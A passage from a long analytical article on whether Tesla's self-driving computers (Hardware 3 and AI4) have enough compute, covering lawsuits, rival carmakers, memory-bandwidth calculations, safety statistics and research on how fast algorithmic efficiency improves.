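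A retrofit is the cheapest way only if the new hardware is enough. If Tesla fits Hardware 4 and that also falls short, it will have to pay again. This may be partly why Musk prefers to wait for a later board, although supply and the work of fitting a new board into an old car could also explain it. The wait may be long. WinFuture cites reports that Tesla has cancelled the improved AI4, the most likely board for a retrofit, because of problems with its memory bandwidth. It also cites reports suggesting that AI5 and AI6 currently use so much power that they could reduce a car's range.

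Tesla has not promised a new computer to the other 92.5% of owners. They did not pay for the software, but they paid for a car that Tesla advertised as having the hardware for it, and some may have planned to buy or subscribe to the software once it worked. They bear the loss, partly through a lower resale value.

An ordinary insurance policy also states what counts as a loss and when the insurer has to pay, but Tesla's promise states neither. Tesla decides whether the hardware has failed. The lack of working software never proves that a computer is too small, so Tesla could put off the decision for as long as it was willing to keep trying. Nearly six years passed between the first Hardware 3 cars and Musk's admission in January 2025. Tesla then went another 23 months without giving a date for the first replacement. Waiting saves the company money, because every year some of these cars crash,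 wear out or go back to Tesla as trade-ins, and the oldest are now more than seven years old.

Tesla has honoured the promise in full only once, when it replaced Hardware 2 and 2.5 for FSD buyers. Even those buyers still do not have the capability that the promise was meant to secure. Someone who bought FSD in 2016 received a second computer, which Tesla now says is also too weak, and would need a third.

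Tesla has so far given Hardware 3 owners a reduced version of its supervised software and the prospect of a transfer with a discount, which requires buying another Tesla. Under the terms in Tesla's *Full Self-Driving Capability Transfers*, the old car then keeps only the basic Autopilot features, which lowers its resale value. The new car cannot drive unsupervised yet either. FSD v15, which Tesla began to release on 21 November 2026 for cars with AI4, still needs an attentive driver, according to 快科技, so the owner would again be relying on Tesla's claim that the car's computer is sufficient.

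### What the courts have decided

Some owners have sued instead of waiting. Thomas LoSavio is a plaintiff in the largest case, in California. In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed buyers there to sue as a class. She thought it reasonable to infer that buyers had got their information from Tesla, including its website, because the company sells directly to customers and did little conventional advertising.

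Tesla appealed, arguing that nothing showed every class member had seen the statement, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, agreed on 16 October 2026. The statement about hardware was on the website's Autopilot page, and a customer could order a car without opening it. The court therefore reversed Lin's certification of all three classes, two for damages and one for an order against Tesla's conduct.

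*Tesla Just Won in Court* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that the ruling leaves open whether the hardware claims were true. The case goes back to Lin. Owners can still sue one by one, or try to form a smaller class of people who can show they saw the statement. Few will sue alone, because a lawyer would cost more than most could recover. A seller can therefore make a false claim about a computer to many people and face few lawsuits, if the claim is on a page that buyers have to look for.

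In February 2025 the law firm Echo Law filed a class action in the Federal Court of Australia for owners of the Tesla Model 3 and Model Y. The owners say that the cars lack the hardware for the autonomy that Tesla advertised. They also complain about sudden braking and battery range. The court has not decided whether they are right about the hardware.

In Austria, two law firms representing several hundred owners are still preparing a suit, according to News.at's *Österreichische Anwälte wollen Tesla klagen* (2026). They intend to base it on warranty, mistake (the buyer would not have agreed to the contract if he had known the truth) and damages. The firms think that buyers who never paid for the software might also have a claim, because the car lacks a property that Tesla advertised. If a court accepted that, everyone with the old computer could have a claim, not only FSD buyers. The lawyers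 estimate that tens of thousands of cars in Austria are affected.

A larger group is organising from the Netherlands. WinFuture reports that it has about 9,500 verified participants from 42 countries, who want refunds for FSD and compensation for their cars' lost value. They too are still preparing to sue.

No court in these cases has decided what Hardware 3 could do with the best possible program. The Ninth Circuit ruled on who could sue together. A Seoul court rejected the Korean owners' suit in October 2026, ruling on what the contract promised. The Austrian and Dutch groups have not yet brought their cases before a judge.

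The Austrian lawyers cite Musk's own statement that the cars need a more powerful computer, and offer no technical analysis. If a court accepts this admission by the seller's chief executive, it has no reason to ask computer scientists whether a better program might make the current computer sufficient. WinFuture observes that the law may treat a faulty part differently from a wrong estimate of how much compute is necessary. Musk's December remark about a defect could therefore matter more than his April one, because an owner with a faulty chip might not have to prove anything about self-driving.

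### Audi, Volvo and Waymo

Other companies have put hardware on the road before the software was ready, though they made narrower claims. In July 2017 Audi presented a new A8 saloon as the first production car developed for Level 3 automation, at which the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the car signals. Its "traffic jam pilot" was supposed to work in slow traffic, at up to 60 kilometres an hour, on motorways with a barrier between the two directions.

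This was a claim that the computer was sufficient, but one that engineers could test before the car went on sale. The conditions were limited, and Audi had a working system to show to journalists. Audi never released the feature, and in 2020 it dropped the plan for that model, citing concerns about liability and the fact that there were no international rules yet for approving the system. In December 2021 Mercedes-Benz got German approval for a similar system in its S-Class, also limited to 60 kilometres an hour. That confirms the task was feasible with hardware from a few years later. It doesn't show whether the A8's own computer would have been reliable enough, because Audi's customers never used it for this.

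Audi's buyers lost little, since Audi had not charged them for the feature in advance.

Volvo came closer to Tesla's position when it unveiled the EX90, a large electric car, in November 2022 and described its hardware as ready for unsupervised driving in the future. The hardware included a roof-mounted lidar and Nvidia computers. Volvo still had not released unsupervised driving for the car in 2025, when it announced that the next model year would have a faster computer with two Nvidia Orin chips, rated together at about 500 TOPS. It offered to fit the same computer, free of charge, to the EX90s it had already sold.

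Volvo presented this as an improvement and did not say that the old computer was too weak for its original purpose. The offer was still more generous than Tesla's, since it covered every owner, whatever options they had bought. It was also much cheaper to provide, because the car had been on sale for only about a year and Volvo had sold a tiny fraction as many cars as the four million Teslas that have Hardware 3. Later in 2025 Volvo stopped fitting the lidar to new cars after a dispute with its supplier, so the faster computer in those cars was no longer connected to the sensors for which Volvo had made the claim.

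Waymo, a sister company of Google, makes no such claim to buyers because it doesn't sell its cars. It has carried paying passengers without a driver since 2020. It develops its sensors and computers in generations. The first cars to offer the public driverless rides were minivans with the fourth generation, in a suburban part of Phoenix. Waymo replaced them in 2023 with Jaguars that use the fifth. It tests each new generation with a specialist behind the wheel, then removes the specialist in one area at a time.

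By the time Waymo lets a car drive alone, it is claiming that the hardware is enough for a program that already exists, in a city where the car has already driven. The company must have privately estimated the compute it would need when it designed each generation, years earlier. Some of those estimates may have been badly wrong, in which case Waymo paid for the mistake itself. Its sixth generation, announced in 2024, has 13 cameras and four lidars, down from 29 and five in the fifth. Waymo could cut the equipment because it had a working system and could measure how much of it the driving needed.

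## Why Hardware 3 fell short, and how to test the claim for its successor

Tesla advertised Hardware 3 by its speed, 144 trillion operations per second, and seven years later Musk gave up on it because of its memory. We can estimate how much the memory mattered from the computer's published specifications. The same calculation gives a rough idea of how large a driving network can run on AI4, the computer Tesla now says is enough.

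### The roofline model

In 2009 Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson, computer scientists at Berkeley, published a simple way to estimate how fast a chip will run a given program. Either the arithmetic or the memory can hold the chip back, so the speed it can reach is the smaller of two numbers:

attainable speed = min(peak operations per second, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

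"Operations per byte" is the number of operations the program performs for each byte it fetches from memory. On a graph, the attainable speed rises in a straight line as this number grows, then levels off at the chip's peak. Engineers call this the roofline model because the graph looks like one side of a roof.

Each of the two chips in Hardware 3 can perform about 74 trillion operations a second and fetch 68 billion bytes a second from its main memory, according to WikiChip's *FSD Chip*. A program therefore has to perform about 1,080 operations for each byte it fetches to keep the processors busy.

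Tesla's networks in 2019 could do this easily. They consisted mostly of convolutions, in which a small grid of weights (the network's parameters) slides across an image and the chip multiplies the same weights by the values beneath them at each position. If the grid stops at 1,200 positions, the chip uses each weight 1,200 times, with one multiplication and one addition each time. Tesla stored each weight in one byte, so the chip performs 2,400 operations per byte.

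Convolutions made up 98.1% of the operations that Tesla's software ran on the chip's neural processors, according to WikiChip's *Inside Tesla’s Neural Processor In The FSD Chip*. Each chip has two of these processors, each with its own 32 megabytes of very fast memory. Once a processor had loaded what it needed for an image, it could finish without going back to main memory, and Tesla said it usually reached at least 80% of its peak speed. The whole computer processed 2,300 camera frames a second. Eight cameras at 36 frames a second deliver 288, so Hardware 3 could run the networks of 2019 on about eight times as many frames as the cameras delivered.

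When the auto-regressive transformers that Tesla uses now produce their output piece by piece, they use each weight only once per piece, which is two operations per byte. At 68 billion bytes a second, a Hardware 3 chip would perform 137 billion operations a second, less than 0.2% of its peak. A real driving network is probably somewhere in between, since the part that interprets the camera images can still use each weight many times.

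Tesla could hardly have planned for this. Its chip team started work in February 2016 and sent the finished design to the factory in August 2017, two months after the first paper on transformers came out. *HOT CHIPS* (McLellan, 2019) reports the goals Tesla's engineers gave in a talk, which were more than 50 TOPS from each chip at 80% utilisation, using less than 40 watts, in a cheap computer that fitted behind the glovebox of existing cars. These were sensible goals for a car part, but none of them estimated what it takes to drive without a human.

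### How large a network fits

Suppose the chip has to read every weight from main memory once for each camera frame. Tesla's release notes for version 13 of FSD give the camera rate as 36 frames a second. If each weight takes one byte, the maximum number of weights is the memory bandwidth, in bytes per second, divided by 36.

| One chip of | Memory bandwidth | Largest network |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware 3, at an eighth of AI4's bandwidth | 28 GB/s | 0.8 billion parameters |
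| Hardware 3, as published | 68 GB/s | 1.9 billion parameters |
| AI4 | 224 GB/s | 6.2 billion parameters |

*Tesla AI Capacity Expansion* (Patel and Kostovic, 2023) calculates AI4's memory bandwidth from the memory type and the width of its connection to the chip. Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026) gives a higher figure of about 384 GB/s, which would raise the limit for AI4 to 10.7 billion parameters. Patel and Kostovic's figure is more likely to be right, because it is 3.3 times the published figure for Hardware 3, and Musk has said that the two designs were supposed to differ by a factor of three.

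Patel and Kostovic also estimate AI4's speed at about 122 TOPS per chip. That is only 1.65 times the speed of Hardware 3, below autoevolution's estimate of three to eight times. If they are right, and AI4 turns out to be just fast enough for self-driving, the Hardware 2 computer of 2016 was too slow by a factor of about 35 instead of 60 to 170.

Some of the assumptions behind the limits in the table make them too high. The chip also has to move camera images and intermediate results through the same memory, and a network that produces its output in ten steps per frame may have to read some of its weights ten times. Other assumptions make the limits too low. Tesla could store each weight in half a byte, run part of the network less often than 36 times a second, or split the network between the computer's two chips, though splitting it would leave the car without a spare if one chip failed.

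Filling all the fast memory inside the processors with weights would raise the limits by no more than 0.1 billion parameters. A Hardware 3 chip has 64 megabytes of this memory, enough for about 67 million one-byte weights, and an AI4 chip has 50% more.

FSD v15 is a good test of the calculation. *【网通社快报】特斯拉在美国市场推出FSD v15* (2026), a Chinese report from 凤凰网, says that Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, said its network had grown from about one billion parameters to about ten billion. Reading ten billion bytes 36 times a second takes 360 GB/s, more than an AI4 chip can deliver if the 224 GB/s figure is correct. But v15 does run on AI4, so Tesla must have found a way around at least one of the assumptions. It would have been wrong to conclude from this calculation a year earlier that a ten-billion-parameter network could never drive a car with AI4.

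### A wrong forecast or a faulty chip

Tesla first said Hardware 3 failed because the company had underestimated the task. In December 2026, it attributed the failure to a faulty part licensed from another company.

At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk instead blamed a part that Tesla had licensed from another company. IT之家 reports that he put Hardware 3's effective memory bandwidth at about an eighth of AI4's, when it should have been a third, and that the licensed part is in the chip's network controller. An eighth of AI4's 224 GB/s is 28 GB/s, or about 40% of the figure Tesla published for Hardware 3 in 2019. The "network" is the wiring inside the chip that carries data between its processors and its memory, so a fault there would slow every transfer even if the memory itself worked perfectly.

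Some older evidence is consistent with this. In 2019 McLellan listed the on-chip network and the memory controller among the parts that Tesla got from other companies. In 2023 Patel and Kostovic noticed that Tesla had increased bandwidth much more than arithmetic speed from one generation to the next, and inferred that Hardware 3 had been hard to use fully. But they were working from the published figures, so they would have inferred the same about a chip with no fault.

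Nobody outside Tesla has confirmed the bandwidth figures, as *Tesla HW3* (Schock, 2026) points out. They would be hard for outsiders to check because the chip only runs code that Tesla has cryptographically signed.

Engineers routinely measure the memory bandwidth of a new chip, and Tesla had its first working chips in December 2017, so it would be surprising if the company had taken many years to notice that more than half of the bandwidth was missing. Slow access to main memory might not have shown up in the 2019 performance figures, though, because the networks of the time made little use of it.

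The designed bandwidth of 68 GB/s would probably have been enough for the software that came before v15. Under the assumptions above, a network of one billion parameters needs 36 GB/s, which is more than the 28 GB/s left by the fault but only about half of 68. The fault may well be why Hardware 3 cannot run the full version of v14. But 68 GB/s would not have been enough for v15, which needs 360 GB/s under the same assumptions, more than five times the designed figure. The tricks that make v15 fit on AI4 would have had to save far more on Hardware 3. If both of Tesla's explanations are true, the growth of the network matters more than the fault, because the network grew by a factor of ten in a single update while the fault reduced bandwidth by a factor of 2.4.

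This doesn't prove that Hardware 3 with its designed bandwidth would have been too weak for unsupervised driving. A program with fewer than two billion parameters might be enough, and nobody has shown otherwise.

The two explanations differ in what Tesla could have known. Tesla could have measured whether the chip met its specification before selling any cars with it, but it had no finished self-driving program whose compute needs it could measure. A generous compute margin would have helped with both problems, but only for shortfalls no larger than the margin.

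### What distillation can save

Notebookcheck's *Tesla to retrofit HW3 cars with AI4 computer and cameras* notes that a software update cannot increase Hardware 3's memory bandwidth. An update can, however, install a program that needs less bandwidth, as Tesla did with FSD v14 Lite, which it made by distillation.

In ordinary training, a driving network learns to predict from a video clip what the human driver did next. In distillation, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the output of a large one (the teacher). If the human in the clip braked, the teacher's output might be 70% for braking, 25% for coasting and 5% for changing lanes. From this the student learns that coasting was also reasonable and changing lanes was a bad idea, which it couldn't have learned from the human's one action. The teacher can also label as much new video as Tesla collects. A distilled network therefore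 often performs much better than a network of the same size trained only on the original data.

The student still has fewer parameters, so it usually can't reproduce everything the teacher does. Training rewards it for matching the teacher on average, and rare situations contribute little to an average. A student that matches its teacher in 99.999% of all seconds on the road still does something different about once every 28 hours of driving. That difference might be a slightly later lane change, which nobody will care about, or it might concern a child behind a parked van, where it could be fatal.

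If Elluswamy's promise held, v14 Lite kept nearly all of v14's features on computers that could not run v14 itself. But it still requires supervision, and Schock concludes that unsupervised driving will not come to Hardware 3. A list of features also doesn't show how much reliability v14 Lite lost. To find that out, somebody would have to compare how often drivers need to intervene with v14 and v14 Lite on the same roads.

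A somewhat less reliable student may be acceptable when an attentive driver can catch its rare mistakes. Without that driver, whether the computer is enough depends on those mistakes. Distillation could therefore make the supervised software workable on Hardware 3 without contradicting Musk's admission about unsupervised driving.

### Is AI4 enough?

Tesla now makes the same claim about AI4. In November 2026 an owner asked Musk whether to wait for a car with the next chip, AI5. Musk replied that AI5 was going into Tesla's humanoid robot and that cars would stay with AI4. "That's enough to solve superhuman driving", he wrote, according to *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites* (Faisal, 2026).

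Electrek had compared this with Hardware 3 in April. Tesla was saying that AI4 was sufficient while planning an improved version with twice the memory, and Electrek thought that such claims from Tesla were no longer credible. That is a good reason not to rely on Musk's word, but unlike in 2019, there is now other evidence. In July 2026, Elluswamy told investors that robotaxis running an early version of v15 had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision in six cities in two states, with no major accident. By 3 December, driverless Teslas with AI4 had covered more than 10 million miles.

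So AI4 is enough for some driverless driving. Whether it is enough for "superhuman" driving depends on how reliable the cars are and where they can go.

The room left on the chip for improvements also matters. FSD v15 reportedly uses most of the chip's capacity, but Tesla has added a new display that generates live video of the car's surroundings as if from a camera above the car. According to 凤凰网, Musk said the display takes half of one neural accelerator. AI4 has three accelerators on each of its two chips, so the display uses about a twelfth of the computer's arithmetic capacity. Tesla could presumably switch it off if driving needed that capacity.

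Musk has also said that Tesla's software on AI4 has become about ten times more efficient. If so, a nearly full chip is less of a problem, because the next version of the software may do more with the same hardware. The figure is hard to assess without knowing which versions he was comparing and on what task. And past gains don't guarantee that efficiency can improve by even another factor of two.

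### The cancelled upgrade

In early December several outlets reported that Tesla had cancelled AI4.5, the improved version of AI4 planned for 2027. Tesla watchers had earlier used the same name for a revised computer that Electrek found in new cars in January. Both Faisal and another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *项目取消！马斯克放弃了，原因曝光* (2026), got the news from The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles*, which cites two people familiar with the matter, so they add no independent evidence. Tesla has not confirmed the decision.

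According to these reports, Tesla switched the chip to LPDDR5X, a low-power memory used in phones, and found that the memory could not move data fast enough. This is plausible because LPDDR5X carries roughly 8.5 to 10.7 billion bits a second on each data line, while AI4's current memory carries 14 billion. Unless Tesla added data lines, the new chip would have had less bandwidth than the old one.

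Musk had publicly mentioned the problem about ten days earlier. He wrote that Tesla had cut the planned memory from 32 to 24 gigabytes per chip because memory was very expensive, and that it was "hard to use 32GB anyway, given memory bandwidth constraints". At AI4's memory bandwidth of 224 GB/s, reading 32 gigabytes once takes a seventh of a second, during which a car at motorway speed travels about four metres.

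The cancelled upgrade would have added only about 10% to AI4's speed and bandwidth, and when Musk announced it in April he gave a mundane reason, that the factory would otherwise have to stay open just to make an outdated chip. A company that urgently needed more compute in its cars would have planned a bigger step, so the cancellation doesn't show that AI4 is too weak. But Tesla would now be worse off if it were wrong about AI4, because it has no better computer ready to put in these cars. Musk also has a strong reason to say that AI4 is enough, as it's the only computer he can sell in a car for now.

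### What ten million miles can prove

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove that they are safe. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It takes about three million miles without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one per million miles. By the same calculation, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is below the human one. That would take 100 cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

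If one person dies along the way, the distance goes up to about 435 million miles. Even then, the test would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet whose true death rate was 20% lower than human drivers' would need to drive about 11 billion miles to demonstrate the difference.

If nobody has died in the 10 million miles that driverless Teslas have covered, the same rule gives an upper limit of about 30 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human rate. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of covering that distance without a death. So we can learn very little from 10 million miles about whether AI4 is superhuman at avoiding fatal crashes.

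Less severe crashes are much more common, so they provide evidence sooner. Kalra and Paddock used human rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, we can be 95% confident that its injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. For reported crashes, the distance is 1.6 million miles. Human drivers would cause about eight reported injuries, on average, over 10 million miles. If the driverless Teslas had caused two or fewer over that distance, that would be good evidence that they injure people less often.

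By this measure, Elluswamy's 380,000 miles were too few. An average human driver has about an even chance of driving that far without a reportable crash, and "no major accident" is a weaker claim than "no reportable crash".

A safer record on injuries doesn't guarantee a safer record on deaths. A computer might be excellent at avoiding collisions at junctions, which cause many injuries, and still fail to recognise an overturned lorry on a motorway at night. Comparisons with human drivers also have to account for where the cars drive. Robotaxis drive mostly in cities, where Americans have more crashes per mile than in rural areas but fewer deaths. People also often don't report minor crashes, while a robotaxi company usually has to, so the company's cars can look worse than they are.

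These calculations are also strictly valid only if the cars keep the same software. A new version may have a different crash rate, so in principle the count should start again with every major update. In practice, throwing away all the earlier miles would be unreasonable, since most updates probably make the cars safer. But Tesla's 10 million miles cover more than one version, and an update that makes the network ten times larger is a major one.

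### Counting interventions

Interventions, when a human driver takes over from the supervised software, give even faster evidence. Tesla says that v15 reduces critical interventions by a factor of 25, but Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company has not given the rate it started from. Faisal (2026) reports in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* that Electrek estimates v15 would now drive roughly 50,000 miles between critical interventions. At that rate, 10 million miles of supervised driving would include about 200 critical interventions, enough to measure the rate quite accurately.

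It is hard to know what would have happened without the driver's intervention. Human drivers have a reported crash about every 530,000 miles. If one critical intervention in ten prevents a crash, v15 without a driver would crash about once every 500,000 miles, which is close to the human rate. If one in two does, it would crash about five times as often as a human. Tesla could narrow this down by replaying the interventions in a simulator, but outsiders would need the data to check the result.

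The great advantage of this evidence over robotaxi miles is that Tesla's customers drive almost everywhere. It could show whether AI4 can handle snow in Minnesota long before Tesla is willing to remove the driver there.

### Limited areas and remote help

The driverless miles come from places that Tesla chose. A company can start in cities with wide streets and good weather, avoid the worst junctions and keep its cars off the road in a storm. This is a sensible way to introduce a dangerous machine, and Waymo does much the same. But a million miles in one city may include thousands of trips down the same streets, so they contain far fewer new situations than a million miles spread across the country. A robotaxi's record in Texas is therefore weak evidence that a customer's AI4 car could drive unsupervised from Chicago to Denver in January.

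The claim is narrower still if the car has a remote helper. Robotaxi companies employ people who can help a stuck car, for example by telling it how to get past a fallen tree, and Tesla was advertising for remote operators in 2024. If a car needs such help every hundred miles, its safety record depends on the computer, the helper and the phone network together. The car may still be very safe, because it stops and waits when its software can't handle a situation. But stopping is not always safe on a motorway, and if a car regularly needs a human to get it moving again, its record is not evidence that its own computer is enough.

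To judge how well AI4 drives without human help, we would need to know how often the cars ask for help and how often a helper prevents a dangerous mistake. The answer matters much more to people who own a car with AI4 than to robotaxi passengers, who are paying for a ride and don't care whether the computer or a person works out how to get around an obstacle. If the driverless service depends on helpers, Tesla would have to provide them for millions of private cars as well, or the owners would have to help the cars themselves.

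## Measurements of how the compute needed for a fixed result falls

Researchers measure algorithmic progress against a fixed result, such as a certain score on a test, which Musk's tenfold efficiency claim lacked. They compare how much compute the methods of different years need to reach that result. If a 2012 method needs 100 units of compute and a 2016 method needs 10, algorithms have become ten times more efficient for that result.

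### Chess on a 1994 computer

Chess suits this kind of measurement because humans and programs share a rating scale. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, showing that a supercomputer was enough for that level of play. It had 30 processors and 480 special chess chips.

*Measuring hardware overhang*, a post from August 2020, estimates how little hardware would have been enough to match Kasparov at chess with better software. The experimenter had Stockfish 8, a strong chess program from 2016, play thousands of games against older programs and against copies of itself that could examine fewer positions. This gave a rating for each amount of computation, and the experimenter used old speed tests to match those amounts to particular computers. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at 68 million instructions a second, slightly below the speed of Intel's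 486-DX4, a desktop chip from 1994 that runs about 70 million.

Computers on sale in 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory, were fast enough to play chess at the world champion's level. Nobody could have known this at the time. The program that showed it came out in 2016, and the best programs of 1994 were much weaker on such a machine, so all the available evidence would have supported an expert who called it too slow.

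The experimenter did not use a real 486, and put the error in the compute estimates at perhaps 20% and certainly less than 50%, which could move the date by a year or two. Memory is a bigger problem. In a reply under *Measuring hardware overhang*, the experimenter said that the test used one gigabyte, which a 486 could handle in principle but which was "almost unheard of" at the time. Chess programs use memory to store positions they have already analysed, so an ordinary 486 with a few megabytes would probably have played somewhat worse. As with Hardware 3, whether the machine was enough depends on more than its speed.

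Modern programs are also written for modern machines, and some of their improvements may help only on those machines. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (July 2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed testing this by running the program that won the 1995 computer championship and a recent Stockfish on both old and new hardware. Other researchers had already run such a test on programs for SAT, the logic problem whose 3-SAT version came up earlier. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that programs from 2019 on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019, so two decades of better algorithms helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

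In chess, modern software cut the compute needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, and by less on the very slow machines of the 1980s. The experimenter guessed that the saving would never exceed a factor of 1,000, and added that no algorithm could run a self-driving car on an Atari. The claim about driving is surely right, but chess experiments can't support it.

### From image recognition to language models

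The first well-known measurement for neural networks came from Hernandez and Brown (2020) at OpenAI, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their baseline was AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. They trained later networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy and counted the operations this took. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

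The factor of 44 depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet got within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after about two thirds of its training, and if its makers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. Results also varied a lot between tasks: in machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed fell 61-fold in only three years.

These figures are for training. A carmaker with a fixed on-board computer cares more about the compute needed to run the trained network, and there is less evidence about that. Hernandez and Brown found one network that matched AlexNet five years later with 18 times less computation per image, a halving every 15 months. Better training can also improve a network without making it larger. Ho and colleagues describe how Andrej Karpathy, the former head of Tesla's AI team, rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits.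 He kept the network's original size but used modern training methods, and it made 60% fewer errors.

For language models, Ho and colleagues relied on statistics, since retraining hundreds of models would have cost too much. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted the next word in standard texts. Their basic formula for the prediction error L is

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

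where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. To include algorithmic progress, they multiplied N and D by factors that grow by a fixed percentage each year. A model from 2020 then behaves like a larger model from 2015 trained on more text. The product of the two factors is the gain in effective compute.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimated that the compute needed for a given prediction error halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The uncertainty compounds over time. Over ten years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 380 if it halved every 14 months, and by a factor of 17 million if it halved every 5 months.

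Later estimates vary even more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a common scale, then estimates how efficiency has improved. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of running a model with a given score and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the non-profit research institute MIRI, draws a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute up to that time.

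Such lines can go badly wrong when they rest on two or three models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If compute fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, gives this example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in the field.)

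| Source | Fixed result | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Error in predicting text | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Test scores, cost of running the model | About 3-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Position on a combined scale | 6-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Score on a combined index | 60-fold by weighted mean, 16-fold by median |
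| Epoch AI | Ability in general, all training included | 10-fold (2 to 50), a best guess |

The last row is Ho's guess, which he writes might change with what he had for breakfast. He also concedes a serious objection to his 2024 study from the researcher Parker Whitfill. The study assumed that all laboratories use equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the statistical analysis can attribute the effect of one to the other, and progress could be up to nine times slower than the study found.

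Part of what these studies call algorithmic progress comes from better training data, some of which larger models produce. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. If that compute counts, the small budget was not enough on its own.

### Why small budgets gain less

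Most of these estimates assume that a better algorithm reduces compute by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this with small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed modern improvements from a transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. The improvements they tested and the switch to the transformer together saved a factor of 7.9, compared with the roughly 22,000 that Ho and colleagues' rate implies for 2012 to 2023.

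Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes, both transformers and LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. Suppose the error of the old method falls in proportion to C^(−a), where C is the compute, and the error of the new method in proportion to C^(−b), with b larger than a. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs an amount proportional to C^(b/a), so

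saving = constant × C^(b/a − 1)

Because b/a is more than 1, the saving grows with the budget and has no single value.

Under this extrapolation, the total saving in compute since 2012 is about 3,360-fold for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, it could be only about 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in computer hardware over a similar period. On these figures, each tenfold increase in the compute budget slightly more than doubles the saving.

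The large figure is much less certain than the small one. The biggest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho objects that the results for large models require "heroically extrapolating" across a factor of about 100,000 in compute. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better data or training after the main run. But their point about small budgets depends least on extrapolation, because they measured those savings directly.

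An annual rate can therefore be high while someone with a fixed budget gains nothing. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers, all with the same design, which needs half the compute of a plain transformer. The saving over an LSTM grows by 63% a year only because the models get bigger, while the saving over a plain transformer stays at a factor of two. A developer who already uses transformers and can't afford a bigger training run doesn't benefit from that growth.

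*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this: capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms don't increase capability until the compute budget grows. The formula isn't meant to describe real AI development exactly, but it shows how a forecaster could be right about the average rate of progress and wrong about every fixed budget.

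None of these experiments measured whether savings in the compute needed to run a network also depend on scale, so a carmaker can't take a rate for its chip directly from them.

### Easy results and frontier results

The rate also depends on how hard the fixed result is. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The smallest amount of training compute used to reach a modest score of 15%, corrected for lucky guesses, fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

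By contrast, the training compute of the best models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of these models' performance to the amount of compute. Improvements shared across the field were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the same period.

Developers have had years to reduce the compute needed for an easy result, and hundreds of them may have tried. The lowest compute on record comes from the most efficient developer, so it falls further as more developers enter the sample. Some of those models may also be unusually good at this one test. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles even among models from the same company, after allowing for release date. A result at the frontier, by contrast, has usually been reached only once or twice, by whoever had the most compute, and there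 is no better model to distil from.

The rate at which prices fall varies just as widely. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers contributed to this fall, as did better algorithms. On one test of hard science questions, algorithms accounted for only about a 3.2-fold fall a year.

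### Who benefits from better efficiency

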